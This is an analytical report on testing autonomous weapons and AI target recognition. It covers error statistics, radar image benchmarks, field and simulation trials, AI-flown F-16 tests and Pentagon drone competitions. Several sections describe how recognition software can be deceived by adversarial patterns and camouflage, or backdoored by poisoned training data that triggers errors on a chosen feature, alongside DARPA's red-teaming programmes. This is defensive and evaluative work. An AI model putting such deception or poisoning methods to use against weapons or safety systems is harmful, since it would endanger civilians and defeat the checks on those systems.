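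The weaker standard can take as much testing as the stronger one. If the machine and the operators both have a true error rate of 10%, showing non-inferiority with a margin of 2 points takes about 3,500 trials per group, slightly more than showing that 8% is better than 10%. A margin of 5 points reduces this to about 570, but it means accepting a machine that makes up to 50% more errors than the operators. The weaker standard takes far fewer trials when the machine is better than the operators. If its true rate is 8%, about 800 trials per group are enough to show that it is below 12%.

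Finding no significant difference does not show non-inferiority. In the *LEAF* results, treating the trials as independent, the true gap between the two models could be anywhere from 15 points in favour of GPT-6 Astra to 10 points in favour of Claude Opus 5.5. A weapons developer with a small enough sample could almost always report "no significant difference from human operators". To show non-inferiority, testers have to set the margin before the test, and the whole confidence interval has to lie on the right side of it.

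Performance can also decline when the standard is applied repeatedly. If each new version's error rate can be up to 2 percentage points higher than the previous version's, the rate can rise from 10% to 20% over five versions that all pass their tests. Comparing every version with the same human baseline prevents this.

### Errors that copies share

An error rate per engagement does not show how errors will cluster when an army uses many copies of a weapon. Suppose it sends out 1,000 drones that each make one attack, with an error rate of 1%. On average, 10 of those attacks will be false engagements. If the drones err independently, the number will usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%.

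Suppose the errors are fully correlated because all the drones run the same software and meet the same misleading conditions. The average is still 10 errors, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000.

Real cases lie in between. For *n* drones with an error rate of *p* and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the variance of the number of errors is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

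The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of errors typically strays from the average. It is about 3 with no correlation, 10 with a correlation of 0.01 and 32 with a correlation of 0.1. Even a weak correlation between the drones' errors makes a bad day much worse, while the average error rate stays the same. Measuring this risk doesn't settle whether a small chance of a very large error is morally worse than frequent small ones.

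Correlation also makes it hard to discover in advance which conditions cause errors. Suppose the software mistakes every lorry for a tank when low sun hits wet roads, which happens on one day in a hundred. Testing on 59 different days would leave a 55% chance of never meeting those conditions. A 95% chance of meeting them at least once would require testing on 299 different days. Flying a thousand drones on each test day instead of one would add almost nothing, because they would all meet the same conditions and one drone is enough to reveal the error.

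## Laboratory tests of target recognition, from clean images to deliberate deception

Running recognition software on recorded images is the cheapest way to collect thousands of trials, since a laboratory can score 30,000 pictures without paying for fuel, a test range or wrecked drones. Many published accuracy figures for target recognition come from such tests, and some are above 95%. The same software's accuracy can drop below 25% when the sensor looks from another angle or the vehicles stand in different terrain, even if nobody is trying to deceive the software.

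### How testers score a system on recorded images

Engineers divide the labelled images into training, validation and test sets, and the Pentagon adds a fourth, withheld set. The usual score is accuracy, measured against the labels people gave the test images.

The way engineers divide images into training and test sets can inflate the score. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates. If engineers assign images to the sets at random, many test images will closely resemble training images, and a high score may reflect little more than memorization. Keeping all the images from one place, day or viewing angle in the same set reduces the problem.

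Labels can also be wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, describe a large collection of radar images that 14 labellers and two inspectors took about four months to annotate, using ordinary photographs and records of where each vehicle stood. The paper still attributes some of the lower scores to noisy labels and misplaced outlines. The labellers also had to leave out some vehicles largely hidden by buildings or trees, so the test lacks some of the hardest cases.

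Wrong labels limit how small an error rate a test can measure. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system will score about 99%. Testers can't confirm an error rate of 0.1% with such labels unless someone rechecks the images where the software's answer differs from the label. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) proposes a way to train radar recognition software despite wrong labels, but testers still need correct labels to score the software.

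### MSTAR and the extended operating conditions

One set of radar images has been the main public benchmark for target recognition for more than 25 years. The Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, collected the images in the 1990s for a programme called Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR). They used synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes recorded along an aircraft's path into a picture of the ground. This kind of radar works at night and through cloud. Metal corners and plates appear as bright points, and their pattern changes with the angle of view.

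The usual test uses radar images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), the training set has 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) of 17°, and the test set has 3,203 taken at 15°. Under these "standard operating conditions", the test images show the same types of vehicle as the training images, from almost the same angle and mostly at the same site.

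The programme's planners knew that conditions in war would be less controlled. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, listed the changes that a system should also handle: other depression angles, turned turrets and open hatches, different equipment, partial concealment, and variation between vehicles of the same type. They warned that methods which compare a target with measured examples are limited to the situations in the reference collection, and they preferred methods that could predict how a vehicle would look in a new situation. Their warning also applies to the deep neural networks that later took over the field, because these learn from examples.

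*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compared the published results. The table gives the methods' average accuracy in each test.

| Test | Types of vehicle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one version of each vehicle | 10 | 99.1% |
| Standard, several versions of two vehicles | 10 | 96.5% |
| Extended, depression angle of 30° | 3 | 98.15% |
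| Extended, depression angle of 45° | 3 | 76.32% |

The table understates the effect of the angle, because the extended tests include only three target types. Guessing would score 33% on those tests and 10% on the standard ones. At 45°, the methods' scores ranged from 36%, barely better than guessing, to 92%.

The survey also found faults in how researchers use MSTAR. Everyone has the test images, so researchers can adjust a method until it does well on them. They have also devised more than 17 versions of the standard test and 33 of the extended one, which makes many results impossible to compare.

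Most studies leave out the collection's only non-vehicle object. For weapons, this omission is the most serious gap, because a test without any non-targets cannot measure a false positive rate. Software that must choose among ten military vehicles will give a passing bus one of those ten names, and an accuracy of 99% does not show how often it would do so with high confidence. Accuracy also counts mistaking a bulldozer for a tank the same as mistaking one model of Soviet tank for another.

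Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an example of what a narrow test can miss. In an October 2020 video, an executive of a military sensor company presented an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets.

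### The Air Force algorithm that was "confidently wrong"

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program for recognising surface-to-surface missiles, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had done well on images from one sensor, which viewed a single missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

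The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its answers, and Military Times also describes it that way, but people sometimes retell it as the accuracy the Air Force believed the system had. Defense One gives neither the number of test images nor the accuracy under the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. The cause is also uncertain, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated the phrase "subtle tweak" for the change, which seems too mild for a new sensor with a near-vertical view.

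Simpson worried more about the system's confidence than about its accuracy. A system's confidence is well calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Here, about 75 of every 100 such answers would have been wrong, instead of 10. If a weapon attacks when its confidence exceeds a threshold, raising the threshold gives little protection unless wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Testers have to compare confidence with results in each set of conditions, since good calibration in one does not guarantee it in another.

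Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces may have many overhead images of a foreign missile but very few from other angles, and they can't easily take more. Simulated images are one remedy. A public data set called SAMPLE pairs real radar images with simulated ones, 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, so that researchers can measure how well simulated images substitute for real ones. But Liu and colleagues note that simulated images differ from real ones in background, noise and reflections from the target.

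### New terrain, angles and sensors

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They used a radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, bare soil and stony ground, from four depression angles and in two frequency bands. The collection has about 97,000 distinct images, each in two formats. They trained ten recognition methods on images taken under some conditions and tested them on images taken under others. The table shows the accuracy of two leading networks and the best result among all ten methods. Random guessing among the 40 vehicle types would score 2.5%.

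| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (images divided at random) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, 15° to 30° | 63.2% | 58.1% | 63.2% |
| Depression angle, 15° to 45° | 45.1% | 41.2% | 45.1% |
| Depression angle, 15° to 60° | 21.3% | 20.5% | 21.3% |
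| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Terrain, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

The networks performed fairly well when the radar signal changed but badly when the angle or terrain did. SARATR-X averaged 19.5% in new terrain but scored only 2.7% in woodland, no better than guessing among the 40 types.

These figures are not rates of false engagement. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a car, and a weapon may not need to identify a lorry's make. The 96% is also somewhat inflated, because the random division can put near-duplicates in both sets. The table does not break down results by weather, and the crew flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain or snow. Radar works through cloud, but wet or snow-covered ground might change the background enough to affect recognition.

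#### Recognising the background

Shaya investigated why new terrain lowered performance so much. He trained a ConvNeXt network on whole images, on images with the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything blacked out except the vehicle and its immediate surroundings. He repeated each experiment three times and averaged the results.

| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar terrain | ATRNet-STAR, new terrain |
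|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |

On MSTAR, the network named the right vehicle in almost three-quarters of images that showed only the ground around it, because the ground around each type of vehicle had enough distinctive features to identify it. Researchers had warned about this in 2004 and 2005, but more than half of studies in the field still use MSTAR, according to Liu and colleagues.

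In new terrain, removing the background raised the network's accuracy by eight points. But the network still got more than two-thirds of the images wrong with only the vehicle visible, so background is only part of the problem. A shortage of training images doesn't explain the failure, since the same network scored 96.8% on new images from the terrain where it had trained.

SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more. With the vehicle blacked out, it scored four to six points higher than ConvNeXt on familiar terrain. The two scored almost the same on whole images, so a buyer who compared only their overall scores would have missed this difference.

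#### Gaps between angles

Shaya also trained networks on every combination of the four depression angles, always with 230 images per type of vehicle, and tested them at the angles he had left out. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

Testers choosing test cells can't assume that a network will perform as well between two tested angles as it does at them. A network trained at 15° and 60° scored about 73% on new images from those two angles, but 58% at 30° and 57% at 45°. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that small changes in input can cause chaotic changes in a learning system's output, and that no theory yet allows testers to estimate performance between the points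 they have tested.

Missing training images can do more damage when they affect only some vehicles. In another experiment, Shaya trained the network on images of all 40 types at 15° but only 30 types at 60°. At 60°, it recognised those 30 types 69% of the time and the other ten only 9% of the time, compared with an average of 22% when no type had training images at 60°. The network had apparently learned to classify anything seen from 60° as one of the 30 types, and it mislabelled about 90% of the images of the other ten this way.

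An army could easily create such a gap, for example by collecting many overhead images of enemy vehicles but few of the buses and farm machinery in the region where it is about to fight. If its test set has the same gap, the score will not reveal it. Shaya suggests referring an image to an analyst when the nearest reference image of a candidate vehicle was taken from a very different angle. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, so it would have to hold its fire and would miss more targets.

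### Deliberate deception

The errors described so far were all accidental, but an enemy can also cause them on purpose, as armies did long before computers. A decoy imitates a target and draws fire, while camouflage hides a target or makes it look like something else. Both can work against people and software.

Recognition software can also err because it may rely on features that a person would ignore. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the software err. The alteration may be a pattern printed on a vehicle, which a soldier would see only as odd paintwork. Popular Science describes an experiment in which a system identified an apple as an iPod because the apple had a paper label with that word on it.

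Data poisoning takes place earlier, when someone tampers with the training data. It may reduce accuracy in general, which ordinary tests can detect. A form that is harder to detect teaches the software to err only when a particular feature is present, so the software scores normally if the test images lack that feature. Withholding the test data from developers helps only if those data happen to include the feature, so testers also need to check where the training data came from and who could have changed it.

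#### Experiments outside the computer

Most research on adversarial examples has altered image files. *VFACamou* (2026) criticises earlier work on deceiving drones for focusing on flat images and neglecting real-world complications, and notes that people can easily spot many of the deceptive patterns. An enemy's pattern has to work in changing light, at various distances and when filmed by a moving camera.

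Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns outdoors against software that detects cars from above. The patterns reduced the software's confidence that a vehicle was present, but the arrangement that worked best in computer tests did not work best outdoors. Simulating weather while designing the patterns did not reliably improve them. A developer who ranks threats by computer tests alone could therefore defend against the wrong one.

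Other experiments are further from battlefield conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used a driving simulator and 1:24 scale model cars. *SAIPAS* (2025) tested a way to deceive radar recognition on the old MSTAR images, without using a radar. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected altered images onto small printed scenes and photographed them. The software missed every vehicle, giving the attack a 100% success rate, but there were few samples. Even ten successes in ten independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

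These studies show that physical deception is possible, but not how often it would work against a military system, which may combine several sensors and watch a target for many seconds. They also differ in what they assume about the attacker. Woo and Lee assume complete knowledge of the software, so their results are close to an upper limit on the danger. That assumption becomes more realistic if an enemy captures a drone intact.

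#### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA has funded work on both defences and attacks. Its earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences and public tools for evaluating them, including a virtual test bed called Armory. Researchers can use Armory to run the same attacks against different defences and compare the results, but it does not reproduce battlefield conditions such as mud, distance and enemy fire.

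According to DARPA's page on SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), researchers had usually tested attacks on AI in simulations or controlled physical settings, and nobody had demonstrated them in operational ones. The risks to AI on the battlefield were therefore "largely unknown". SABER is meant to assess those risks by assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

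SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan in which the team prepares for four months, spends nine months on exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, and then repeats the process with drones. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argued that earlier work had focused too much on the AI model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the process of building the model.

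The design addresses two weaknesses of the laboratory studies. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicles have colour cameras and laser scanners, the drones have colour and thermal cameras, and the red team must consider several sensors together. Organisers also vary how much the team knows about a system, so the exercises could show how much an enemy gains from inside knowledge.

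As of early December 2026, SABER had apparently published no exercise results, and its contracts are recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. Some of the results will concern navigation, since the ground vehicles use AI to drive themselves across rough country, and those results may not apply to target recognition.

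### Random conditions and a chosen worst case

Suppose a drone's software misses 2% of tanks in ordinary conditions and 60% of tanks under a certain kind of cover. If 5% of tanks happen to have that cover, the average is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%.

An enemy who learns of the weakness will use the cover more. If half the tanks have it, the drone misses 31% of all tanks, and if they all do, it misses 60%, even though the software and its error rate in each condition are unchanged. In general, if condition *i* has an error rate of *eᵢ* and makes up a share *wᵢ* of cases, the average is the sum of the *wᵢeᵢ*, while the worst case is the largest *eᵢ*. In war, the enemy sets some of the shares that a random test leaves to chance.

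Even a large number of random trials can miss a weakness that an attacker could find. Suppose one surface pattern in a million deceives the software. A test with 10,000 random patterns would miss the weakness 99% of the time. An attacker needs only one such pattern, and if he has a copy of the software, he can use its responses to work towards one instead of searching at random. A random test with no errors therefore puts an upper limit on how common such patterns are likely to be, but does not show how easily an attacker could find one.

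However, judging every weapon by the worst imaginable input would be too strict. Camouflage takes time and money, can slip or get dirty, and may make a tank easier for people to see. An enemy may also know little about the software. A more useful measure is the error rate that a capable red team can cause with a stated budget, time limit and level of access. That rate depends on the team's skill, so a failure to deceive the weapon is weaker evidence than a success.

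The figure will also go out of date. Suppose the drone misses 5% of tanks when it enters service. The enemy recovers one that failed to explode, experiments with it, and within three months has fitted half its tanks with a cover that hides them from the drone 60% of the time. If the drone still misses 5% of the others, it now misses about a third of all tanks.

Engineers can lower the identification threshold to find more of the disguised tanks, but this also produces more false identifications, which may harm civilians. They can retrain the software instead, but then they have to test it again. Even the new test covers only the methods the enemy has used up to that point, and some deceptions, such as live jamming, need trials outside the laboratory.

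### Weighting the scores by condition

Laboratory tests are best at finding relative weaknesses, because testers can change one condition and hold the others fixed. Liu and colleagues and Shaya both found that networks that did well on familiar ground performed very poorly when the terrain changed, but they got different results for which network did better. In new terrain, SARATR-X beat ConvNeXt by 19.5% to 16.5% in the original benchmark, while ConvNeXt won by 22.8% to 16.8% in Shaya's experiments, which used different training settings. The evidence for the weakness is stronger than the evidence for the ranking, and a commander could reasonably refuse to use either network in terrain where it had not been trained.

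To forecast accuracy from such scores, testers need to know how often each condition will occur. If SARATR-X met unfamiliar terrain in 10% of cases and otherwise performed as it did in the standard test, its accuracy would be about 89%. If it met unfamiliar terrain in 60% of cases, its accuracy would be about 50%. Those percentages cannot be found in the image collection because they depend on where the fighting takes place, the weather, how many civilians stay behind and what the enemy does.

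## Field trials and simulation

Tests on recorded images cover only the recognition step of an engagement. Testers have to run the whole weapon to find errors in the later steps, such as a missed order to stop. They usually begin in computer simulation and finish on a range where soldiers play the enemy. Along the way, the trials become more realistic but also more expensive and fewer. American trials since 2020 have shown that AI can fly a fighter jet in a dogfight and that cheap attack drones can cover 15 kilometres. The published results do not include a rate of false engagements.

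### From simulation to the range

The developers of a tank-hunting drone first connect its decision software to a simulated aircraft, cameras and terrain. If the simulation runs faster than real time, they can fly thousands of missions overnight. They can also include situations nobody would stage with a live warhead, such as a tank beside a crowded bus. They can then add the drone's own computer, to see whether it makes decisions in time, and an operator at a real control station, to see whether that person can stop an attack.

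The next stage, called live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing, mixes real and simulated parts. Live parts are real people and equipment, virtual parts are simulated vehicles that real people operate, and constructive parts are simulated vehicles that software controls. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to begin with mostly constructive parts and to bring in virtual and live ones as the system matures. In one trial, a real drone might fly over an empty range while a computer feeds it a simulated column of tanks and a pilot in a simulator flies a friendly helicopter through the same airspace. Testers can also fire simulated missiles at a real aircraft without danger. But if the drone receives the simulated tanks as coordinates in a data message, the trial doesn't test whether its camera would have found them.

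Developers can also install the software in a surrogate, a stand-in vehicle that is cheaper or better understood than the weapon. The guidebook suggests starting with simulated physics, then moving to a small, cheap drone, a modified fighter jet and finally the intended aircraft. Even a foam hobby aircraft can be a simple surrogate that costs little to crash, but it has room for only a small computer and may not show how the software interacts with the rest of the weapon.

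The actual weapon first flies over a range where a safety operator can take control. It then joins exercises in which an opposing force jams radio and satellite navigation, sets out decoys and tries to hide.

### How testers validate a simulator

Software can behave differently in a simulator than in the real world, a difference engineers call the reality gap, because the simulation leaves something out, such as dust on a lens or a driver who brakes unexpectedly. The Department of Defense guidebook lists some less obvious causes. Simulation programs handle rotation in different ways, which causes trouble when testers connect them. Decision software tuned for normal speed may also behave unrealistically when testers speed up the simulation, and they then lose much of the advantage of simulating.

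To validate a simulator, testers use it to predict the results of live trials, then run those trials and compare the results with the predictions. They need live trials that engineers did not use to adjust the simulator, for the same reason that they withhold test images from developers. They should compare results separately for each condition, because a simulator that is too easy in fog and too hard in sunshine can still predict the right average. They should also compare individual steps. If the simulated drone detects a tank at two kilometres and the real one detects it at one, the simulator is wrong even if both drones hit the tank.

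The number of live trials limits how precisely a simulator can be checked against reality. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will break off 95% of attacks when people walk into view, and the real drone does so in 38 of 40 live trials. That matches the prediction, but it is also compatible with a true rate from 83% to 99%. A million more simulated attacks would not narrow this range, because they would only make the estimate of the simulator's own rate more precise.

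If the comparison goes well, officials can accredit the simulator, meaning they accept it for a particular use. A simulator that accurately predicts daytime flights over desert may still be wrong about night flights over a city.

### Choosing what to test

Even a good simulator cannot cover every situation. The Institute for Defense Analyses study *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) argues that random sampling does not solve the problem, because testers of autonomous systems probably won't know how often each situation will arise, even when there is no enemy. The argument does not apply to simple systems, such as anti-lock brakes that respond to one sensor. For machines that combine many sensors and work out their own courses of action, the study concludes that testers have to search for problem areas and find out why the errors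 occur.

In boundary testing, software searches for conditions where the simulated results change quickly. Suppose a simulated drone always breaks off an attack if people appear at least eight seconds before impact, and never does if they appear less than four seconds before. Testers would learn little from more trials at 20 seconds or at one. They should use their live flights to test the range between four and eight seconds, where a small change in timing can determine whether the drone kills people. The Department of Defense guidebook says the method needs a sufficiently realistic model. If the model is wrong, testers will look for the boundary in the wrong place.

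Failure-path testing follows a sequence of events that could end badly. Testers might cut a drone's satellite navigation, fill its memory and then order it to stop, to see whether it still fails safely. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) describes a failure of this kind that nobody had caught in advance. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications when they crossed the international date line, though the pilots got home safely. There are too many possible sequences to list, so the method depends heavily on the testers' imagination.

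When a test produces an error, the final result rarely shows the cause. If the drone attacks a bus, it may have mistaken the bus for a tank, recognised the bus but wrongly classified it as the enemy's, or classified it correctly and then chosen a bad action. Each fault needs a different repair. Sparrow and colleagues therefore want testers to record what the software detects and infers along the way, and the guidebook recommends similar instruments, which it calls "cognitive instrumentation". These records can also expose lucky successes, such as a drone hitting the right tank because it recognised the background rather than the tank. The guidebook acknowledges, however, that the records may not be enough to explain a neural network's decision.

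#### Limits, certificates and missions

Engineers can enforce runtime limits with a simple, predictable program that monitors the AI and takes control if the AI breaks a fixed rule, for example by descending too low or leaving its permitted area. This makes risky manoeuvres safer to test. It can also protect people in war, but only from dangers that the monitor can detect. The monitor can easily enforce a rule against crossing a line on a map because a drone can usually determine its position, but a rule against attacking civilians depends on recognising them, so the monitor may make the same mistake as the AI. Testers should also record how often the monitor steps in, since a flight may have avoided an accident only because the monitor intervened several times.

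Task-based certification approves a system for particular tasks, much as a pilot qualifies for one kind of flying at a time. A drone might get approval to attack ships on the open sea long before it gets approval to attack in a harbour full of ferries. This suits the evidence better than a single approval for the whole weapon, because testers can match each approval to the conditions they have tried. Commanders then have to respect the limits, and testers still have to check the transitions between tasks, because a drone that searches well and attacks well can pass the wrong target from the search to the attack.

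In mission-based testing, the weapon works alongside crewed and uncrewed units against a range of threats. The Department of Defense guidebook calls for testers to examine the combined effects of threats, which separate tests can miss. A drone may handle jamming when its view is clear and smoke when its radio link works, but fail when it faces both at once. These exercises are expensive and hard to schedule, and some threats are difficult to imitate.

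The guidebook also calls for testing to continue after a weapon enters service, partly because many of the most harmful failures are very rare. That is sensible, but it means some errors will first appear in a real operation.

### AI in air combat

Air combat shows how results change between simulation and flight. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme began in 2019, and its software has since moved from simulations to real jets.

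#### The simulated contest of 2020

In August 2020, AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another in the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. The winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. The AI won 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The Center for Public Integrity reported that Banger never fired a shot.

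Aviation Week's article *DARPA* details several ways in which the contest's rules favoured the machine. The AI received perfect information about both aircraft. It did not have to aim a real gun or decide when to fire, because a plane inflicted damage whenever it kept its opponent inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long. Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the forces of a hard turn, which spared him strain but also deprived him of cues that pilots are used to. The simulation also left out the training rules that forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take certain head-on shots. Both sides routinely broke those rules, but Banger said habit made him reluctant to do so and the AI exploited this.

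The conditions favoured the human in one respect, since Banger could change his tactics between rounds while the AI could not learn during the event. In the last round he took the fight down towards the minimum altitude. Heron's agents had broken that limit in almost half of defensive situations in earlier trials, but the developers had since worked on the fault, and the AI stayed above the minimum.

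The contest shows that AI could outfly this pilot under these rules. But the five rounds involved only one human and, even if they were independent, are compatible with a true win rate as low as 55%. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, told Fortune (2020), "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone".

#### The flights against a human pilot

ACE then moved its software to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that a computer can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Four teams flew different algorithms against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot stood by. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory,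 the agents also had to keep the jet within real airspace boundaries.

Engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. One change was a limit on closing speed, which they added to the training because pilots thought the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Shield AI, one of the developers, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that precision and safety improved.

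In September 2023, the X-62A faced an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during these dogfights, according to Kohler.

DARPA has not claimed that AI beat a human pilot in these flights, though people sometimes cite them as proof that it did. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls them the first in-air tests of an AI-flown F-16 against a human-piloted one, and does not name a winner. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reported that officials refused to release the win-loss ratio, citing national security. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely, and that asking who won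 would not capture everything the team had learned. The only public score against a human is therefore the 5–0 result in the simulator.

A win-loss ratio would also have been hard to interpret, because several developers supplied agents and engineers kept revising them, sometimes switching versions during a flight. Combining wins and losses from different versions would not give the success rate of any one version.

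In real flight, the AI also kept its best advantage from 2020. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the X-62A agent received data about its opponent directly, without having to find the opponent with sensors. The data may have been fewer than 100 values, while real sensors can produce megabits per second that contain gaps and false alarms. The flights also lacked a contested environment and an uncooperative enemy. The only other aircraft in the fight was the designated opponent, so the AI had no opportunity to attack an airliner or a friendly jet by mistake, and the dogfights could test flying skill but not produce a rate of false engagements.

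Safe flight is a separate achievement, and the evidence for it is better. The aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). But Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the test pilot school, noted that there was no procedure for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

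#### Missiles, sensors and standard F-16s

Later trials have filled some of these gaps. In 2025 the test pilot school and Lockheed Martin ran Have Remy, a project on evading missiles. Aerospace America reports that engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied physics, hoping that real flight would fall within the variations. The best agents advanced to more detailed simulators, and at least five went on to about six live flights against simulated missiles. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

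The participants agreed that the agents' skills had carried over to the real jet. They were not trying to measure how often the AI escaped, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. Lockheed counted more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist (2026), which also reported that engineers corrected the code and loaded it onto the jet within hours. It is unclear whether they repeatedly retrained the agents after flights. If they did, the later flights partly tested the corrections, so they are weaker evidence that the original training worked.

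| Date | Aircraft | Opponent or target | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Human pilot in a simulator | AI won 5–0 |
| December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft | AI flew the jet, with some differences from simulation |
| September 2023 | X-62A | F-16 with a human pilot | Safe flight, no win-loss ratio |
| Autumn 2025 | X-62A | Simulated missiles | Skills transferred, no escape rate |
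| April 2026 | X-62A | Real airborne target | AI intercepted it with live infrared data |
| Mid-2026 | Modified standard F-16 | None named | AI controlled the flight |

The April 2026 trial matters because the AI had to work from a real sensor. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the AI used live infrared data to direct the jet towards its target. An intercept of this kind does not show whether the AI could pick an enemy out of mixed traffic.

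DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a control kit, with a pilot aboard to supervise. The next programme will use several such jets for combat beyond visual range. DARPA wants the work to feed into collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed ones. Valpiani, by then a general at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how AI would perform in the confusion of war. Published research may not answer them soon. It mostly covers combat between two aircraft, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), and real flight data are scarce, costly and often classified.

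### The Pentagon's drone competitions

The Pentagon has released more numbers about small attack drones. Its Drone Dominance Program runs competitions called Gauntlets. Military operators fly the drones, and the best performers win orders. In the first Gauntlet, in February and March 2026, 11 of 26 companies qualified for orders. The British company Skycutter came first with 99.3 points, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

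That figure is not a hit rate, because the scores also reflected ease of use and operators' preferences. A drone can therefore score highly partly because soldiers find it convenient. Officials also warned that the ranking was only a snapshot of how the invited companies performed in these missions.

The second Gauntlet was larger. In the June qualifiers, 49 companies entered 79 systems, according to Eurasia Review's *U.S. Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators then flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone at Fort Carson, Colorado. All 11 types in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 kilometres.

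The drones probably improved, but the two figures may not be directly comparable because one is a share of drones and the other is a count of types. A type might pass even if only some of its drones went the full distance.

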